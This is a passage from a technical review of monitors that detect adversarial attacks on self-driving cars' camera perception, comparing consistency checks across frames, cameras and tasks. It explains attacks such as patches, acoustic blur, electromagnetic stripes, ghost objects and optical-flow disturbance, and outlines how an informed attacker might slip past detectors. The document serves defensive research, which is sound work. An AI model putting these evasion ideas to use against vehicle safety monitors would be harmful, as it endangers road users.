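In Mu's test, the patch lowered the network's mAP from 0.46 to 0.22, and ADAV raised it to 0.36. The best of three alternative defences, which smooths areas of dense fine detail, reached 0.30. ADAV recovered a little over half of the loss, which is useful, but the "cleaned" outputs in the queue are often still worse than those from unpatched frames. If Mu used only BDD100K's one annotated frame per clip, each figure is based on about 100 frames.

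We also can't tell from a change in mAP how many pedestrians the detector lost or recovered. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, point out that mAP falls when a patch breaks a person's box into fragments or makes it too small, even though a car would still brake for such a box. They count an attack as successful only if at least one person in the image has no predicted box touching them. By that stricter measure, both the damage from Mu's patch and the benefit of ADAV might look quite different.

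### Why a false flag costs less here

At 30 frames a second, a false positive rate of 19% means nearly six false flags a second. A detector that stopped the car at each flag would be unusable. In ADAV, however, a flag only starts the search for a patch, and if no square stands out, ADAV masks nothing. On clean video, the network's mAP was 0.44 with ADAV, only 0.02 lower than without it, so most false flags do little more than add computing time.

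*ARES* (2025) similarly runs a fast detector by default and switches to a slower, more robust one after an alarm. Here too, a false alarm mainly adds delay, provided the slower detector still finishes before the car needs its output.

ADAV could occasionally make a more serious mistake, such as masking a pedestrian. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the network's output changes, and the pixels most responsible for the change may be the pedestrian's. Mu reports no such case, and the small drop in mAP suggests that this didn't happen often to objects in general. But mAP is an average over all objects, so it can't rule out a few dangerous cases.

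### What is lost without optical flow

Even between clean frames, ADAV's mean error was more than half of what it was with a patch. Much of this error presumably comes from the motion of the scene. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second, so a parked van that was 15 metres ahead is now 8 metres away, and its box is almost twice as wide.

The fixed grid makes this worse. When a car moves to another part of the picture, different candidates show it, so the mean squared error is much the same as if one car had vanished and another had appeared. Optical flow could move the earlier box to its expected position before the comparison.

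Turns are probably the hardest case. In the junction turn described earlier, the scene would shift by nearly 30% of the picture's width in half a second. At a red light, the clean error should be small, so an attack could add more error without exceeding a threshold chosen for moving traffic. A threshold that depends on speed and steering might help, but Mu gives no results for different speeds or manoeuvres.

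A shorter gap between frames would reduce the shift, but a slowly growing patch would then change the output less from one comparison to the next.

An object's motion can also help reveal an attack. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues trained a network to guess an object's class from the movement and shape of its box over time. Their detector, PercepGuard, raises an alarm if the guess differs from the label, for example when a "person" moves like a car. On BDD100K, it detected up to 99% of ordinary patch attacks with a false positive rate of at most 5%. Attackers who knew about the detector reduced its recall to 85.6%, but adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object restored recall to 99% in simulation.

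PercepGuard needs a bounding box to track, so it is suited to detecting wrong labels, not vanished objects. It also has limited resistance to attackers who know about the defense. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on cameras that automatically follow a target, reduced the detection rate of an adapted version of PercepGuard to 2.8%, below the false positive rate that Man and colleagues had measured.

### Comparing a frame with a simplified copy

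Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, avoid the problem of motion by comparing two versions of the same frame. They reduce the number of colour levels in a copy and run the object detection network YOLOv3 on both versions. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) introduced this technique for detecting attacks on image classifiers.

An ordinary image has 256 levels for each colour, or 8 bits. With 4 bits it has only 16, so a value of 100 rounds to 102. If an attacker raises the value to 103, it also rounds to 102, which removes the noise at that pixel. A car still looks like a car in the simplified copy, so a large difference between the detector's outputs on the original and the copy suggests an attack.

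To compare the outputs, the detector pairs boxes that have the same class and overlap sufficiently. It then adds up three parts, each with its own weight:

- **Matched boxes** contribute according to the area that only one box of each pair covers, and to the difference in their confidence.
- **Boxes found only in the original** contribute according to their share of the total box area in the original, and to their confidence.
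- **Boxes found only in the copy** contribute in the same way, using the total box area in the copy.

Each area share x passes through the function F(x) = x/(x + a), where a is a constant. Suppose the original contains a bus covering 60,000 pixels, a car covering 15,000 and a pedestrian covering 2,400. If the copy loses the bus, the missing share is 78%, but if it loses the pedestrian, the share is only 3%. With a = 0.5, F gives 0.61 for the bus and 0.06 for the pedestrian. The confidence term doesn't depend on size and reduces this gap somewhat. (As printed, the pseudocode also lists every matched box as missing, presumably by mistake.)

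Li and Velipasalar give small boxes less weight because simplifying a clean frame mostly affects small objects. Mean average precision counts all boxes equally, so it would cause more false alarms. But a small box may be a distant pedestrian, and if an attack removed that box, the change in the weighted score could be too small to distinguish from the ordinary effects of simplification. AdvIT's box score also weights all boxes equally, so it is more sensitive to missing small objects but more prone to false alarms.

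### Why the mismatch has to last

The detector raises an alarm only if the distance exceeds the threshold in several frames in a row. Chai, Lu and Velipasalar, in *Weighted Average Precision*, a revised paper with the same main title, express the rule as a product:

I = Π 1(D_i > μ)

D_i is the distance for frame i and μ is the threshold. Each factor is 1 if the distance exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so a single normal frame makes the product 0. The 2020 formula multiplied signs (+1 or −1), so one suspicious frame and two normal ones would also have produced +1.

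The rule follows from how a car uses detections. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into paths and bridges short gaps. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe a common setting at 30 frames a second, where the tracker keeps a lost object for 60 frames and accepts a new one after 6. An attack that only erases an object would have to succeed in 60 frames in a row. Even with an independent 98% chance of success in each frame, it would do so only about 30% of the time.

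Jia and colleagues also designed a much faster attack. It erases an object's box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker links the false box to the object, calculates a false sideways speed and follows a path away from the real object. On 20 BDD clips, attacking three consecutive frames worked nearly every time, while erasing alone worked at most 25% of the time. The false path could last up to two seconds after the attack ended.

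Li and Velipasalar chose a three-frame rule because of this result. However, the attack needed only two to three frames on average, and sometimes just one, so some successful attacks would end before the detector could raise an alarm.

### Results for noise and brightness

Li and Velipasalar inserted attacked frames into video from BDD and Cityscapes. The optimised noise came from the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a small change that misleads the network. They also tested random Gaussian noise and changes in brightness, neither of which uses knowledge of the network. The table gives the accuracy with 7-bit colour:

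| Disturbance | One frame | Three frames |
|---|---|---|
| C&W noise | 72.1% | 85.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| Brightness change | 68.1% | 73.8% |

Elsewhere, the same paper gives a single-frame accuracy of about 84% for C&W noise on both datasets, also with 7-bit colour. Waiting for three frames raised accuracy by either 13 percentage points or almost nothing, depending on which figure is right.

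Accuracy is probably lower for Gaussian noise and brightness because rounding colours removes little of a large random change and doesn't reverse a change in brightness, so the network may make the same mistake on both versions. It is also unclear whether a detector should flag every brightness change, since driving out of a tunnel causes one too.

The mildest simplification worked best. In the more detailed results, the accuracy for C&W noise was 84% with 7 bits (128 levels) but 59% with 3 bits. Coarser colours remove more noise but presumably also change the network's output on clean frames.

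Chai and colleagues tested C&W and four attacks that don't need access to the network, but left out Gaussian noise and brightness. Single-frame accuracy on BDD was 72 to 73%, and the three-frame rule raised it to between 91 and 98%.

Such a large improvement is hard to explain if half of the frames were attacked. The single-frame accuracy for C&W noise was 72.3%, so even a detector that caught every attacked frame would have flagged 55% of the clean ones. If its errors were independent, it would flag three clean frames in a row 17% of the time, and the three-frame accuracy would be about 91%, but Chai and colleagues report 97.6%. Neighbouring frames tend to cause the same errors, which should push the accuracy below 91%. A test set with many more clean frames than attacked ones could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't state the proportion.

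### Attackers who know the method

Neither detector was tested against an adaptive attack. Li and Velipasalar argue only that their distance measure may still work better than mAP against such an attack. For image classifiers, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) shows that an attacker who knows the defense can find noise that fools the classifier both before and after the image is simplified. Xiao and colleagues did much the same against their blur check.

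As Mu argues, even a patch that changes over time would have to pass ADAV's consistency check, but an attacker might pass it by hiding one pedestrian instead of every object. Suppose the pedestrian affects 20 of the 25,200 candidates. The numbers describing those 20 candidates would have to change by about 79 pixels each to raise the mean squared error by 5, and an increase of 5 is less than the error's standard deviation on clean frames. To hide the pedestrian, the attacker only has to lower the confidence of those candidates below the detection threshold.

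## Agreement across cameras and across tasks: two detectors from 2026

ADAV and the weighted-average-precision detector both compare two outputs of the same network, using images from the same camera. But a car usually has several cameras and may run several networks on each frame, so a monitor can make other comparisons. Two detectors from 2026 do this. AD², from February, combines images from three cameras at two successive moments. In August, a team at the chip maker Qualcomm presented a detector that compares object detection with instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately.

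### AD²: a learned check

AD² receives six images at a time, one from each of three cameras with overlapping views at moment t−1 and another three at moment t. It processes them as follows:

1. Convert the images into features, lists of numbers that describe what the images contain.
2. Pass the features through a spatial attention block, which relates the different views to each other.
3. Pass them through a temporal attention block, which relates the two moments.
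4. Classify the sample as clean or as one of three known attacks.

An attention block replaces each feature with a weighted mix of features, giving the most weight to those that match it best. If three features have match scores of 2, 0 and 0, the standard formula gives them weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Training determines what counts as a match. In principle, a van that appears in the left camera's view but not in the overlapping part of the front camera's view could stand out at this stage.

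AdvIT and the crop check use a fixed comparison, so we can work out in advance which attacks will lower the score. AD² instead has 1.1 million parameters trained on labelled examples. Its attention blocks allow it to compare cameras and moments, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. If attacked images look different from clean ones, AD² can learn to detect that difference instead. Unlike the crop check, it also needs examples of attacks to train on.

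### Blur, ghost objects and stripes

The first attack uses sound. Many cameras have a stabilizer that measures the camera's movement with an inertial sensor and compensates for it. Ji, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Poltergeist* that carefully designed sounds can make the sensor register movement when the camera is still. The stabilizer then compensates for movement that never happened, which blurs the image.

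The second attack adds ghost objects, which are detections of things that aren't there. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Steal Now and Attack Later* to slow object detection, because a network that finds hundreds of boxes needs more time to sort them. The attacker collects pictures of objects that detection networks recognize easily. A program divides the target image into a grid, pastes these objects into cells with few detections, and shrinks the changes until they fit within the allowed limit, while trying to keep the false boxes. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's network, and an attack costs less than a dollar on average.

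The third attack uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured stripes. A camera sensor records only one colour per pixel, in rows that alternate between red-green and green-blue. If interference makes the camera lose a row during transmission, the software can assign the wrong colours to the rows that follow. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulate this in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* by replacing each value in an affected row with the value below it, so green is read as red, or blue as green. On BDD100K images taken in clear weather, 13 to 20 stripes reduced the mAP of the HybridNets network from 0.755 to 0.250.

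AD²'s developers used this simulation, so its realism matters. Liao and colleagues compared it with 100 photographs that other researchers took during real attacks at three strengths. They put simulated stripes in the same places and measured how much accuracy about a dozen detection networks lost. The losses from real and simulated stripes didn't differ significantly. This is decent evidence that the simulation does realistic damage, but not that its stripes match real ones pixel by pixel. A classifier could learn to recognize the simulation's exact replacement rule, which a real attack may follow only roughly.

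### What the attacks did to simulated cars

The developers first measured the damage in CARLA, a driving simulator, using two driving systems called Transfuser and Interfuser. Both turn camera and lidar data into steering and braking commands. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic violations. Here are the scores for acoustic blur:

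| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Every fourth frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Every eleventh frame | 36 | 70 |

The systems ran at 20 frames a second, so "every eleventh frame" means slightly less than twice a second. Even that rate caused Transfuser to collide twice.

These results are a problem for alarm rules like Li and Velipasalar's, which wait for several suspicious frames in a row. If an attacker blurred every fourth frame, the detector could flag every blurred frame correctly and still never raise an alarm. The rule makes more sense in a car whose tracker fills short gaps in detection, but Transfuser plans its path without such a tracker.

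The other two attacks gave less regular results. Ghost objects with a limit of 4 steps out of 255 lowered Transfuser's score to 23.4 when they were in every frame and to 1.1 when they were in every fourth frame. The strongest stripes stopped it almost at once when they were in every frame, but didn't affect its score when they were in every fourth. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine stripe tests, compared with 74.2 without an attack. In the unattacked run, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

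Each score probably comes from one drive or very few, and the developers mention that simulation runs vary. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to be due to chance, but I wouldn't read much into the order of the smaller effects.

### The detection test

For the detection test, the developers recorded Transfuser driving one route for training and another for testing. This gave 11,210 training samples and 4,450 test samples. The table shows the overall accuracy and the share of each class that each method labelled correctly:

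| Method | Overall | Clean | Blur | Ghost objects | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CyberDet | 98.1% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Sharpness measure | 58.5% | 89.8% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Kernel PCA | 40.2% | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

CyberDet computes differences within the input image and passes them to a classifier based on ResNet, a widely used image network. The sharpness measure calculates how abruptly brightness changes across the image. Kernel PCA learns what the features of normal images have in common and flags images that don't fit. Kernel PCA's accuracy is no higher than the 40% that a detector would get by labeling every sample clean.

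CyberDet made about 85 mistakes. At 20 frames a second, its 2.5% false positive rate would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, so AD²'s advantage could matter a great deal in practice. AD² also has about a twentieth of CyberDet's parameters and takes less time per sample.

However, the test set is less varied than its size suggests. The developers combined clean and attacked images in every possible order and labelled each sample according to the later moment. The class sizes fit exactly if every recorded moment appears in ten versions:

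| Images at t−1 | Images at t | Versions | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | Clean |
| Attacked | Clean | 3 | Clean |
| Clean | Attacked | 3 | The attack at t |
| Attacked | Attacked | 3 | The attack at t |

In that case, the 4,450 test samples come from only 445 different moments, spaced one second apart and covering about seven and a half minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in 445 independent moments, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.7%, or nearly 500 false alarms an hour.

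### Consistency or visible traces?

The same table helps to show whether AD² detects inconsistency at all. A detector that measured only how well the two moments agree would flag the three versions in which an attack begins and the three in which an attack has just ended. If two attacked moments look alike, it would pass the three in which the attack continues. It would then flag half of the attacked samples and three quarters of the clean ones.

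A mismatch between the moments therefore can't by itself explain AD²'s perfect score. AD² also has to determine which moment was altered, and the easiest way to do that is to recognize the attack in the current images. Comparing the three cameras might also help if the attack affects each view differently.

The baseline results also suggest that the attacks leave recognizable traces. The sharpness measure detected every blurred sample, with a false positive rate of 0.8%, without comparing different cameras or points in time. CyberDet performed nearly as well as AD² by looking for patterns in the image itself.

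*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) detects electromagnetic attacks without comparing any outputs. It uses pixels at the edge of a sensor that a shield keeps permanently dark, so interference can change their values but light from the scene can't. On four real sensors, a simple threshold on the spread of these values gave an AUC of 98.0 to 99.6%. The researchers had to imitate the dark pixels by covering part of the sensor, because most commercial sensors don't give users access to the real ones. They placed the antenna at most 20 centimetres away, and at that distance the stripes had already disappeared.

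An ablation, which removes part of a system to see how much it contributes, could show whether AD² needs consistency to detect these attacks. The developers could feed AD² the same moment twice, or replace the side views with images from another street. If its accuracy stayed near 100%, it wouldn't need consistency. The supplement contains no such ablation.

The answer matters most for attacks that AD² wasn't trained on. The training and test routes differ, but the three attack types are the same. A detector that relies on consistency might be more likely to catch a fourth type than one that has learned to recognize blur and stripes. Moving from simulation to real cameras is also a risk, because rain on a lens or motion blur at night could resemble an attack, and sensor noise could hide the faint traces of ghost objects.

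The AD² paper doesn't test an attacker who knows about the detector. It argues that such an attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible for blur and stripes but doesn't apply to ghost objects, because that attack is digital and the attacker can set each pixel directly. An attacker with a copy of AD² could try to add noise that makes it output "clean".

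Some newer attacks are also designed to look consistent. *AdvMTO* (2026) generates camera and lidar data from the same simulated object and takes earlier frames into account. It also describes SABER, an earlier attack that places an object in the scene to hide other vehicles and allows for perspective and occlusion across views and frames. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) uses a fixed pattern on a vehicle. As the viewing angle changes, the pattern makes the vehicle's estimated position drift gradually, like that of a moving vehicle. Neither of the two 2026 detectors has been tested against an attack of this kind.

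### Comparing two tasks on one frame

The Qualcomm detector needs only one camera and one frame. It works because noise designed to fool one network usually affects another network differently.

The idea of comparing tasks is older than the 2026 detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares the edges in the camera image with those in a depth map and a semantic segmentation. On a clean image, the outline of a car should appear in about the same place in all three. The detector flags the image if agreement between the edges falls below a threshold.

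Qualcomm's detector compares lists of objects instead of edges. One network performs object detection and the other instance segmentation, and both provide a box and a label for each object. The program then computes a consistency score:

1. Compute the IoU between every box from the first network and every box from the second, taking the labels into account.
2. Discard pairs whose IoU is below a threshold.
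3. Count the remaining matches.
4. Calculate the score from the number of matches and the lengths of the two lists.

A common way to combine such counts is 2m/(d + s), where m is the number of matches and d and s are the numbers of objects in the two lists. The detector may weight the counts differently, but this version is enough to show how the score behaves in a street with ten objects:

| Situation | Object detection | Instance segmentation | Matches | Score |
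|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frame, one distant car missed | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Attack adds 30 false boxes to one output | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Attack changes one pedestrian's label in one output | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Attack removes one pedestrian from one output | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Attack removes one pedestrian from both outputs | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |

This accounts for labels and extra boxes, which AdvIT's box score ignores. But one missing pedestrian still looks like an ordinary disagreement about a distant car. If the pedestrian disappears from both outputs, the outputs agree perfectly.

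### Thirty pairs of networks

The Qualcomm team tested all 30 pairings of six object detection networks with five instance segmentation networks. They attacked BDD100K validation images with PGD, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255. All 30 pairs had an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%.

If the scores for clean and attacked frames follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 85% that flags 1% of clean frames would catch only about 20% of attacked frames. With an AUC of 99.9%, it would catch about 98% of them.

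The best pairs, such as Faster R-CNN with Mask R-CNN, used the same type of backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) and had similar overall designs. The team's explanation is that the attack carries over between similar networks but causes different errors in each, while between dissimilar networks it carries over poorly and causes less inconsistency.

This explanation isn't entirely convincing, because an attack that ruins one output and leaves the other correct should make the two disagree strongly. In the team's figures, given below, a case like this has the lowest consistency score. A simpler explanation may be that Mask2Former, one of the segmentation networks, finds far too many objects even in clean images. The pairs that include it then disagree without any attack, which makes an attack harder to distinguish.

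The strength of the noise matters too. The table shows how an attack aimed at Faster R-CNN affected both networks in one of the best pairs, with mAP on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Largest change, in steps out of 255 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 28.4 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 25.4 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 18.7 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 1.5 |

The headline result is for a 16-step attack, which leaves almost no correct detections. The team reports a lower AUC for weaker noise. A 4-step attack still reduces Faster R-CNN's accuracy by more than a third, and a car could be in danger long before the detector's mAP reaches zero.

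### Attacking both networks

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool both networks in compatible ways. The team first tried a joint attack, which increases the sum of both networks' errors. They then added a term that rewards agreement:

L_total = β L_con + (1 − β)(L_det + L_seg)

L_det and L_seg are the errors of the two networks, and L_con measures the similarity of their candidate boxes before the programs remove duplicates. The weight β sets how much the attacker values agreement over damage. Like Houdini's stand-in for mIoU, L_con provides a usable gradient where the final score has none. An attacker could try a similar substitute against the detector by Klingner and colleagues, who had argued that its missing gradient makes a direct attack impossible.

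| Attack | Detection mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Object detection only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Instance segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both, without the agreement term | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with the agreement term | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The agreement term raised the score from its lowest value more than halfway to the clean level, and the attack still destroyed nearly all correct detections. With β at 0.995, the detector's AUC fell to 95%. The team still considers this very high, but at a 1% false positive rate, the detector would probably miss about half of the attacks.

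This adaptive test is more direct than the one for the crop check, because the attacker aims at agreement between the outputs. But the attack tries to do more damage than a real attacker needs. Making two networks agree on a completely false scene is difficult, since the false boxes have to match in position, size and label. A real attacker could just make both networks miss one pedestrian, because they already agree on everything else. The team didn't test an attack with this smaller goal.

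### A printed stop sign

The team also tried the detector outdoors. They printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to fool the object detection network and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the pattern fooled object detection, but instance segmentation still found the sign. The detector recorded an alert because the two results disagreed. The team hadn't connected the alert to the car's driving functions.

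This is useful evidence because the pattern had to work when printed and seen from a distance by a real camera. It also shows that comparing tasks works on a sign that has been in view from the first frame, because the check doesn't need a clean earlier image. However, the demonstration was small, with no reported false positive rate, and the pattern targeted only one of the two networks. A sign designed to fool both would be a harder test. The number of other objects in view may also matter. By the formula above, losing the sign lowers the score to 0.67 if the only other object is one car, but only to 0.95 if there are nine other objects.

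### How flow and crop checks might compare

No one has tested AD² or the Qualcomm detector side by side with AdvIT, output warping or the crop check. AD²'s baselines include none of the three, and the Qualcomm team compared their detector only with RobustDet, a network built to keep working under attack rather than to detect attacks. The newer detectors' scores near 100% therefore don't establish that they are better, especially since AdvIT and the crop check also scored close to 100% when an attack changed the whole output.

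The Qualcomm results give some support to the idea behind the crop check, that finely tuned noise has different effects when the conditions change. The 2026 test found that its effects differed between newer networks, including some built on transformers. The test didn't involve cropping, so the crop check would still need to be tested on those networks.

The older consistency checks may miss blur attacks like those in AD². Blur isn't tuned to a particular crop, so the outputs for two crops of a blurred frame may miss the same cars and therefore agree. If the blur lasts for several frames, AdvIT's pseudo frames will be blurred too. A classifier that recognizes blur could flag these frames even when every output agrees. A consistency check might still be useful for catching a new kind of noise that the classifier wasn't trained on. A car could run both, but the combined false positive rate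 would be at least as high as that of the worse detector, and nobody has measured it.

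## Where frame-to-frame checks fail: disturbed flow and patterns present in every frame

AdvIT and the output-warping monitors predict the current frame, or its labels, from earlier ones. The prediction can be wrong because the optical flow is wrong. Even an accurate prediction won't reveal the network's error if the pattern that misleads the network is present in both frames and causes the same error in each. Researchers have studied both problems, but nearly always without running a consistency check, so most conclusions about how these problems affect the detectors are inferences.

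### What a wrong flow does to a check

Suppose a car 100 pixels wide moves 6 pixels to the right between two frames, but an attacker makes the flow estimator output 6 pixels to the left. A monitor that moves the previous box along the flow places it 12 pixels from the car's real position, and its IoU with a correct current box falls from 1 to 0.79. For a pedestrian 20 pixels wide, the same error lowers the IoU to 0.25. If the attacker only reduces the estimated flow to zero, the IoU is 0.89 for the car and 0.54 for the pedestrian.

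The perception network has made no mistake in any of these cases, so disturbing the flow mostly causes false alarms. The harm they do depends on how the car responds. ADAV responds to a flag only by searching for a patch, but an attacker could easily stop a car that braked at every alarm.

Wrong flow can hide a real attack only if it matches the network's wrong output. Making a wide car vanish from a pseudo frame takes flow errors of around 100 pixels, as calculated for AdvIT, but shifting an object takes much smaller errors. Jia and colleagues' attack on trackers moves an object's box slightly to one side. If the attacker also changed the flow on that object by the same distance, the warped box and the false box would coincide, and the monitor would not detect the attack. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

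### Noise that changes the flow of one vehicle

*Attacking Optical Flow* showed in 2019 that a patch covering less than 1% of the picture can disturb a flow network. A printed version on a board in front of a camera also worked. But these patches damage the flow over a wide area, which makes the attack easy to notice in the flow map.

In *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (2022), Koren and colleagues kept the damage local with the consistency term described earlier, which penalizes changes to the flow outside the target. They targeted vehicles in KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, and tested five flow networks. They altered only one of the two frames, usually by an average of about one step out of 255.

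When the noise covered the whole picture, the penalty removed about 60% of the unwanted flow change outside the vehicles, but the error on the vehicles grew by 60%. When the noise was only on the vehicles, the penalty reduced the unwanted change by 35% and left the error on the vehicles about the same. In one example with stronger noise, the flow for a car moving right pointed left, so the reversed flow in the calculation above is realistic.

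All five networks use pyramid-like encoders, a type of design that the 2019 patches had barely affected. A defender who replaced FlowNet 2.0 with a pyramid network might gain some protection against patches, but shouldn't expect the same against noise.

Koren and colleagues also measured how suspicious the attacked flow looked. One of their three scores was the warping error, the colour difference between one frame and the other after warping. At the same level of suspicion, the attack with the penalty distorted the estimated time to collision up to three times as much as the attack without it. This advantage was much smaller when the noise was only on the vehicles.

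The warping error is averaged over the whole picture, so a single car with the wrong flow adds little to it. AdvIT's mIoU has the same weakness, although it compares labels rather than colours. The test with the warping error is direct evidence against the simplest flow-based detector, but it compares scores without setting a threshold, so it gives no recall or false positive rate. For AdvIT and output warping, the conclusion is an inference. Xiao and colleagues' adaptive test did send the attack through the flow estimator, but its targets changed the whole output.

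### Infrared lights

The attacks on KITTI were digital, but *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that disturbs the flow with real light. The researchers mounted nine infrared lights on a plastic plate, moved it along a track in front of a camera, and changed the brightness of the lights from frame to frame. People can't see infrared light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it. These brightness changes violate the constant-brightness assumption behind optical flow.

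On the researchers' scale, a score of 1 means the flow map is blank. With its usual settings, the RAFT network scored 0.82 without the attack and 0.92 with it. If the scale is linear, more than half of the measured motion disappeared. PWC-Net, an older pyramid network, reached similar scores under attack.

The attack scored lower on faster objects. For RAFT, the score fell from 0.93 at 6 cm/s to 0.84 at 33 cm/s. You et al. conclude that the attack works better on slow objects. This isn't certain, because faster objects produce more flow even without the attack, and the speed test lists no scores for that case.

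The speeds are more realistic than they sound, because an object crossing the view at 33 cm/s one metre from the camera moves through the picture about as fast as a car crossing at 50 km/h 42 metres away. The lighting is a bigger problem, because the tests took place in a closed box at distances of up to 1.2 metres. The attack already became harder under the brightest lamps, so sunlight might overwhelm it. The researchers assume that most cameras have no infrared filter because they have to work in low light. That is plausible for the surveillance cameras in their examples, but a colour camera in a car may well have one.

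They did not test a consistency detector. As the calculation above shows, blank flow alone would cause only mild disagreement for large objects and more for narrow ones. The lights might also change what the perception network detects in the image. If the lights hid an object only in the bright frames, its box would appear and disappear, and a frame-to-frame check would probably detect the change.

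### Cleaning the frames before computing the flow

An obvious remedy is to remove suspicious areas from the frames before estimating the flow. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) tested two existing methods that do this on a wide range of flow networks. Both detect areas with unusually strong fine detail. LGS then smooths these areas, while ILP fills them in from their surroundings.

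Scheurer and colleagues conclude that the defences give "a false sense of security". The defences made the flow worse on clean scenes, and they made every network tested except FlowNetC, an early design, less robust to patch attacks. Some of the attacks were designed to account for the defences, which is the right way to test them.

This is probably because flow estimation needs fine detail. A flow network matches points by their texture. A filter that searches for patches by their strong local contrast can also flag leaves, railings and road markings. If the filter removes such an area from one frame but not from the next, the network can't match that area between the two frames.

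FlowNetC is one of the building blocks of FlowNet 2.0, the flow estimator AdvIT uses, but the exception may not extend to the larger network. The study measured flow quality and did not test how well a consistency check performs. Still, a defender who put one of these filters in front of AdvIT would probably get worse pseudo frames on clean video and have to lower the threshold.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that preserves image detail. It shifts the image by a few pixels in different directions, computes the network's internal features for each version, shifts the features back and averages them. Features of real objects should line up again, while the effects of finely tuned noise differ from one shift to the next and partly cancel. Like the crop check, this method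 relies on the fragility of tuned noise.

For optical flow, Lao and colleagues' method removed at most 29.2% of the error that attacks had caused, compared with up to 71.9% for stereo matching, which estimates depth from two cameras. If an attack increased the average flow error from 2 to 12 pixels, even the best result would leave an error of about 9 pixels. The method did better than the filters, but a detector can't yet rely on repaired flow.

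### When an attack on the classifier also changes the flow

The attacks described so far target the flow itself. In *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2022) found that attacks on a video classifier can damage the flow even when the attacker only wants a wrong label. They used short clips of human actions, such as playing the flute. Noise limited to 8 steps out of 255 cut accuracy on one dataset from 86.6% to 10.5%. The attacks also visibly distorted the flow, and the attacked clips had a much higher warping error than clean ones.

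The classifier in these experiments receives only the optical flow that RAFT computes from the video, so an attacker can't fool it without changing the flow. But noise could mislead a driving network that takes the image directly and leave the flow nearly intact. These results therefore don't establish that a consistency check would detect an attack on such a network.

Another attack, which included a penalty for changing the flow, lowered accuracy only to 64.5%, so the attacker had to give up most of the damage. For the same reason, this trade-off might be much weaker in a driving network. An attack that shifted the colour of whole frames barely distorted the flow, yet accuracy dropped from 84% to 34%, so even small flow errors can matter to a network that depends on flow.

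The colour shift still raised the warping error, because the warped frame had a different tint from the real one. AdvIT and the output-warping monitors wouldn't use that error, since they compare only the network's outputs. A monitor could add the colour comparison with little extra computation, but headlights and tunnel exits would also raise the error.

Zhang and colleagues used the warping error as a defence. Before classifying a clip, they adjusted its pixels so that the frames fit the estimated motion better. Against the ordinary attack, this brought accuracy back to 73.9%. An attack designed to work around the adjustment reduced accuracy to 20.5%, or 25.5% when the defence also checked the motion backwards and over longer gaps. These last two figures come from only 200 clips, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. A motion check that works well against ordinary attacks can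 therefore fail against an informed attacker, although this study tested repair rather than detection.

### Noise fixed to the image and patterns painted on objects

An attacker can also leave the optical flow undisturbed and put the same pattern in every frame. How well frame-to-frame checks work then depends on whether the pattern stays at a fixed place in the image or moves with an object.

In the row of eight pixels used earlier, the car moves from pixels 3 and 4 to pixels 5 and 6. In the table below, the letters a to h are noise values that an attacker adds to the same eight pixels in every frame, while p and q are two marks painted on the car:

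| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, current frame | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Fixed noise, pseudo frame | a | b | ? | ? | c | d | g | h |
| Painted marks, current frame | – | – | – | – | p | q | – | – |
| Painted marks, pseudo frame | – | – | ? | ? | p | q | – | – |

Warping carries the fixed noise along with the car, so the car in the pseudo frame has the values c and d where the current frame has e and f. If the noise works only in its exact position, the network recognizes the car in the pseudo frame but not in the real one, and AdvIT raises an alarm. The painted marks are on the same part of the car in both frames, so the network can make the same mistake in both.

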